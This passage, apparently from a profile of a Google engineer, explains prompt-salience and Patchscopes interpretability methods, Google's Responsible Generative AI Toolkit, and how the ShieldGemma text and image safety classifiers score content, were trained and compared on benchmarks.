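This research suggests that gradient maps often contain useful information, particularly in long texts, but fail too often and too unpredictably to establish a cause on their own. That fits PAIR's advice to treat salience as a source of hypotheses. Sequence Salience puts an editor beside the map so that users can test those hypotheses by changing the prompt.

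Developers can also edit the prompt without making a salience map first. Ye and colleagues got their best results overall by removing one example at a time and measuring the change. Doing this with the restaurant prompt would take three extra runs. It also needs no gradients, which developers can't get from a model they reach only through a company's API. Salience maps save the most work when a prompt has too many parts to remove one by one.

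### Patchscopes: putting an internal state into words

Mullins's Google Research page lists a different kind of interpretability work, the interactive article *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (July 2024), which explains a method called Patchscopes to a general audience. Nada Hussein, Asma Ghandeharioun, Mullins, Emily Reif, Jimbo Wilson, Nithum Thain and Dixon wrote it. Dixon also worked on *Patchscopes* (2024), the research paper that introduced the method, but Mullins is not an author of that paper.

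As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a new list of numbers for every token, called a hidden representation. Patchscopes copies one of these lists into a second run of the model, with a prompt that gets the model to describe it. One of the article's examples uses the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales":

1. The model reads the phrase, and the researchers save the hidden representation of "Wales" at one layer.
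2. They write an inspection prompt with a few names and descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and a placeholder, "x", at the end.
3. When the model processes this second prompt, they replace the hidden representation of "x" with the saved one.
4. The model continues the pattern and writes a description of whatever the inserted numbers represent.

Hussein and colleagues repeated this for each of the model's 40 layers and had another language model score the descriptions by comparing them with Wikipedia's. The model usually identified who or what a name referred to in the first half of its layers. With a different inspection prompt, the researchers could ask for a particular fact, such as the largest city of the country whose representation they had inserted.

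The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from hidden representations. Patchscopes needs no such training and was more accurate in the early layers on seven of eight tasks, though probes did better in some later layers on four of them. Hussein and colleagues caution that they have no general rules for choosing the prompt and the layers, and that the model sometimes writes false descriptions. In the Diana example, they insert the hidden representation at the first layer, so nearly the whole model processes it again, and a description may include knowledge that the model added during this second run.

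A salience map estimates which parts of the input a response is sensitive to, but it doesn't show how the model interpreted them. Patchscopes looks for information in a hidden representation, whether or not the model uses it in its response. In the restaurant app, salience led the developer to the onion soup. A Patchscope could test whether the model had connected "Quiche Lorraine" with eggs before it wrote its analysis.

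## Safety tools and model releases for Gemma, and the present role

Google released Sequence Salience as part of the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, which it launched with the first Gemma models in February 2024. Anyone can download a Gemma model and run it on their own machines, where Google can't filter the inputs or outputs. The Toolkit offers developers guidance and tools to do that filtering themselves.

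### The Responsible Generative AI Toolkit

The collection's home page, Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit*, divides the work into four stages. A company building a homework helper, for example, first writes a policy on what the app should and shouldn't produce, then adjusts the prompt or fine-tunes the model to follow that policy. Next it tests the result, partly through red teaming, in which people try to make the model produce output it shouldn't. Finally, it adds filters for the model's text input and output.

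The Toolkit has written guidance for each stage and several tools, some of which Mullins worked on.

| Tool | What it does | Mullins's documented part |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | Shows which parts of a prompt influenced a response | Most frequent contributor to the public code |
| Model Alignment | Rewrites a prompt to follow the developer's feedback | Announced it for Google |
| LLM Comparator | Shows two sets of responses side by side | A link on Mullins's GitHub profile |
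| SynthID Text | Adds a hidden watermark to a model's text and detects it later | Announced it and wrote an introductory article |
| ShieldGemma | Judges whether text breaks a content policy | Core contributor |

In *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* (2024), Mullins announced SynthID Text, Model Alignment and an easier way to run LIT on Google Cloud. SynthID Text slightly changes how a model chooses among likely tokens, leaving a statistical pattern that software can recognise. Mullins's profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists the article "Introducing SynthID Text" and an update to the tool's online demo.

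With Model Alignment, a developer describes what is wrong with a model's responses, or writes a set of guidelines, and a language model revises the prompt accordingly. The LIT update let developers run models from Hugging Face on Google's servers and calculate salience for them. LIT could also connect to Gemini, Google's main family of models, but only to generate text, so users couldn't make salience maps of Gemini's responses.

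Developers can use LLM Comparator, which PAIR developed, to compare two models, two prompts for the same model, or two fine-tuned versions of it. Its GitHub repository is now marked as a public archive, so people can still copy the code, but developers no longer update it there. A second repository on Mullins's profile, with Google's documentation for generative AI, is marked as deprecated and awaiting archiving. Neither label includes a replacement. Mullins has pinned both repositories to the profile, but people can pin projects they contributed little to.

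The Toolkit has outlasted these repositories. In July 2026, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) still directed developers to it for guidance on preventing misuse.

### ShieldGemma: turning a policy into a score

Google announced the ShieldGemma models in July 2024 in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*. According to that announcement, the Toolkit already included ready-made classifiers from Google Cloud and a method for building a classifier from a small number of examples. In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu, Mullins and colleagues (2024) describe how they made the models. Mullins is third of the four core contributors, and the paper doesn't specify what each of them did.

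ShieldGemma is a set of three models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned from Gemma 2. They target sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. The team also wrote policies for violence and obscenity but reported no separate results for them.

To check a text, the software goes through these steps:

1. It puts the text into a prompt with one policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text breaks it. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No".
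2. ShieldGemma calculates how likely each of those two tokens is as the start of the answer.
3. A formula turns the two values into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The software repeats this for the other policies and takes the highest score as the overall result.
5. If the score is above a threshold that the developer has chosen, the application blocks the text.

The developer can use the classifier to check a user's prompt or the model's response. When checking a response, the classifier also takes the user's prompt as input, because the same sentence can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question it answers.

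The formula for the score is:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL(Yes) is the log likelihood of "Yes", the natural logarithm of its probability. T and α are settings, which the team set to 1 and 0 in its tests. With those values, the formula reduces to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, with other tokens making up the rest, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

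Raising T brings the score closer to 0.5. With T = 2, the same example would score about 0.63. Raising α has the same effect, which is strongest when the model gives both answers a low probability. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.002 and "No" had 0.001, the basic formula would give 0.67, even though both answers were very unlikely. With α = 0.1, the score would be about 0.50, which better reflects the uncertainty.

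A score is more useful than a yes or no because apps differ in how much risk they can accept. A text that scores 0.75 would be too risky for an app with a threshold of 0.5, but acceptable for one with a threshold of 0.8. Zeng and colleagues advise developers to adjust the threshold because the models can be too strict and block helpful responses.

### Synthetic text with human labels

Language models generated most of the training text. Gemini listed topics that might lead to harmful content, along with uses such as emails and tweets, and models then produced 100,000 prompts and prompt-response pairs from these lists. One prompt in the hate speech category was a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Chefs are not a protected group, so it is doubtful whether this request breaks the policy. The team therefore had people assign the final labels.

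The team got another 20,000 examples by using one model to generate suggestions for making the data harder or more varied and a second model to apply them. They added 14,000 examples from Anthropic's public collection of conversations between people and AI models.

That was far more than they wanted to label, so they reduced it to 15,000. They grouped similar examples and drew from each group in turn to keep the selection varied, mostly picking those the first Gemma model was least certain about, with a violation probability close to 0.5. Three people labelled each example, and the majority decided the final label. The team used 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing.

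Zeng and colleagues also tried to stop the classifier from treating groups of people differently. They used a model to swap identity terms in the training examples, such as one nationality for another, and gave each new version the original label. People then removed bad substitutions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may still give different verdicts when only the group changes, and that it can miss harm that depends on cultural context.

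### What the 2024 results show

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works at a given threshold. Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the policy, and recall is the share of policy-breaking texts that the classifier flags. Suppose 20 of 100 texts break the policy, and the classifier flags 25 texts, including 15 of those 20. Its precision is 15/25, or 60 per cent, and its recall is 15/20, or 75 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.67.

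A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it (AU-PRC) summarises this trade-off. A perfect classifier gets 1, while one that assigned scores at random would get roughly the share of texts that break the policy, or 0.2 in this example.

Zeng and colleagues compared ShieldGemma with Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and OpenAI's GPT-4 on two public test sets. OpenAI Moderation contains 1,680 texts from the web, and ToxicChat contains about 10,000 prompts to a chatbot.

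| Model | OpenAI Moderation: F1 | OpenAI Moderation: AU-PRC | ToxicChat: F1 | ToxicChat: AU-PRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.812 | 0.887 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.907 | 0.694 | 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.805 | 0.886 | 0.729 | 0.811 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.758 | 0.847 | 0.616 | 0.626 |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | not given | 0.708 | not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | not given | 0.683 | not given |

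The paper's abstract reports gains of 10.8 per cent over Llama Guard and 4.3 per cent over WildGuard. Both figures are for the 9-billion-parameter model and are differences in percentage points between averages over the two test sets. The gain over WildGuard is in F1, while the gain over Llama Guard is in AU-PRC and is measured against the first version, although the second was already out.

The lead over WildGuard comes entirely from the OpenAI Moderation texts. On ToxicChat, WildGuard did slightly better than the two smaller ShieldGemma models, contrary to the paper's statement that all ShieldGemma models outperform all the others. The comparison also favours ShieldGemma because the team reported its F1 at the best threshold, while WildGuard gives only a yes or no, with no threshold to adjust.

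The largest model's AU-PRC was on average less than two points higher than the smallest one's, so a developer who needs quick and cheap filtering would lose little by choosing the smallest.

All of these results come from ShieldGemma's own developers and date from 2024, so they don't cover comparisons with the classifiers of 2026 or performance against newer ways of getting past filters. ShieldGemma is also optional. A developer can add it to protect the users of a homework helper, but someone who downloads Gemma to produce harmful text can leave it out.

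### ShieldGemma 2: the same method for images

*ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan, Mullins and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to images in April 2025. Mullins is again listed third, this time among five core contributors. The 4-billion-parameter model builds on Gemma 3. Its three standard policies cover sexually explicit images, dangerous content, and violence and gore. Developers can write their own policies, although the team trained the model only on these three.

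The scoring formula is the same, but this time Gemini labelled the training images, with a few examples to guide it. This saved the cost of human raters and made new policies quicker to add, but the classifier can also learn Gemini's mistakes.

The training images came from two main sources. Google's Imagen models generated about 10,000 for each policy, from prompts that combined a topic, a setting, a place and an artistic style. The team also chose 120,000 real images from a large web collection, using a text classifier to find captions that suggested a violation. For harder cases, they looked for image prompts that the first ShieldGemma and a larger Gemini-based judge classified differently. Without these borderline examples, F1 on the team's own test fell from 93.7 to 91.3 per cent for dangerous content and from 85.0 to 82.3 per cent for violence.

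On that test, ShieldGemma 2 had a higher F1 score for all three policies than GPT-4o mini, the unmodified Gemma 3 model and the image classifier LlavaGuard. GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard were furthest behind on violence. GPT-4o mini caught every violent image, but only 40 per cent of the images it flagged were violent under Google's policy, compared with 80 per cent for ShieldGemma 2.

The test images came from Google's own generation process, which may have made them easier for a model trained on similar images. The team also tested the model on UnsafeBench, an outside collection, after relabelling its images to fit Google's policies. ShieldGemma 2's F1 for sexual content was 64.2 per cent on UnsafeBench, down from 88.6 per cent on the internal test. The best of the other models reached 57.1 per cent. For dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged more harmless images than GPT-4o mini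 and Gemma 3, but it found all the dangerous ones, while they found 80 per cent.

ShieldGemma 2 classifies one image at a time. The team didn't design it for conversations that mix text and pictures, or for pictures that are harmful only because of the words printed on them. Developers can still download both generations through Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation and fine-tune them further.

### Mullins's part in the Gemma models

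Mullins also worked on the Gemma models. Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues' *Gemma* (2024), Riviere, Pathak and colleagues' *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) list Mullins as a contributor, though not a core contributor, and don't describe anyone's tasks. Three of Mullins's co-authors on Sequence Salience, Tenney, Pandya and Dixon, are also on the first Gemma list, so Mullins's contribution to that release may have been the prompt debugger.

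The later lists suggest a larger role. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) lists Mullins fourth among ten core contributors. It describes a small model that turns text into embeddings, which software can use to search for texts by meaning. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026), which describes a set of translation models, lists Mullins as a contributor outside the core group. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* includes Mullins and Dixon in an alphabetical list of 76 core contributors.

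Some of this work was probably on the code that lets other people run the models. Developers who download a model's weights also need software that performs the right calculations with them, and many use Transformers, an open-source library that Hugging Face maintains. Exceeds AI, a service that summarises programmers' activity, credits Mullins with implementing Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n in Transformers, including the parts that combine text with images and audio.

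The summary is automatic and refers to someone else's copy of the library, so it is weaker evidence than the original repository. But copies normally keep the original programmers' names, and other details fit. Exceeds AI also credits Mullins with improving the software for MTEB, a benchmark for embedding models, and dates activity to September 2025, the month EmbeddingGemma came out. EmbeddingGemma's developers used MTEB to test it.

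### Present role and public statements

Mullins's latest confirmed job title is "Software Engineer", in the byline of Mullins's Toolkit post of 23 October 2024, which doesn't name a team. An undated Hugging Face profile lists Mullins's affiliation as Google and shows recent activity on Gemma 4 models. The Gemma 4 report, from July 2026, is credited to the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind. Mullins therefore probably still worked for Google in mid-2026, but the team is uncertain because contributor lists can include people from several departments.

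LIT has had no new release since December 2024, and Mullins's work that can be dated after that has been on ShieldGemma 2 and the Gemma models. Mullins's Hugging Face profile still lists interpretability first among interests, followed by "model understanding" and "human-ai interaction".

In the October 2024 post, Mullins calls prompt debugging "essential for responsible AI development" and says the new tools should help people build AI responsibly "regardless of the model they choose". This fits Mullins's work on LIT, which also supports models from other companies. But the post is a product announcement in which "we" means Google, so it is weak evidence of Mullins's personal opinions. In it, Mullins discusses watermarks, prompts and content policies, and takes no position on catastrophic risks from AI, regulation, or whether companies should release model weights. Working at Google and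 on open models doesn't establish Mullins's views on these questions either.
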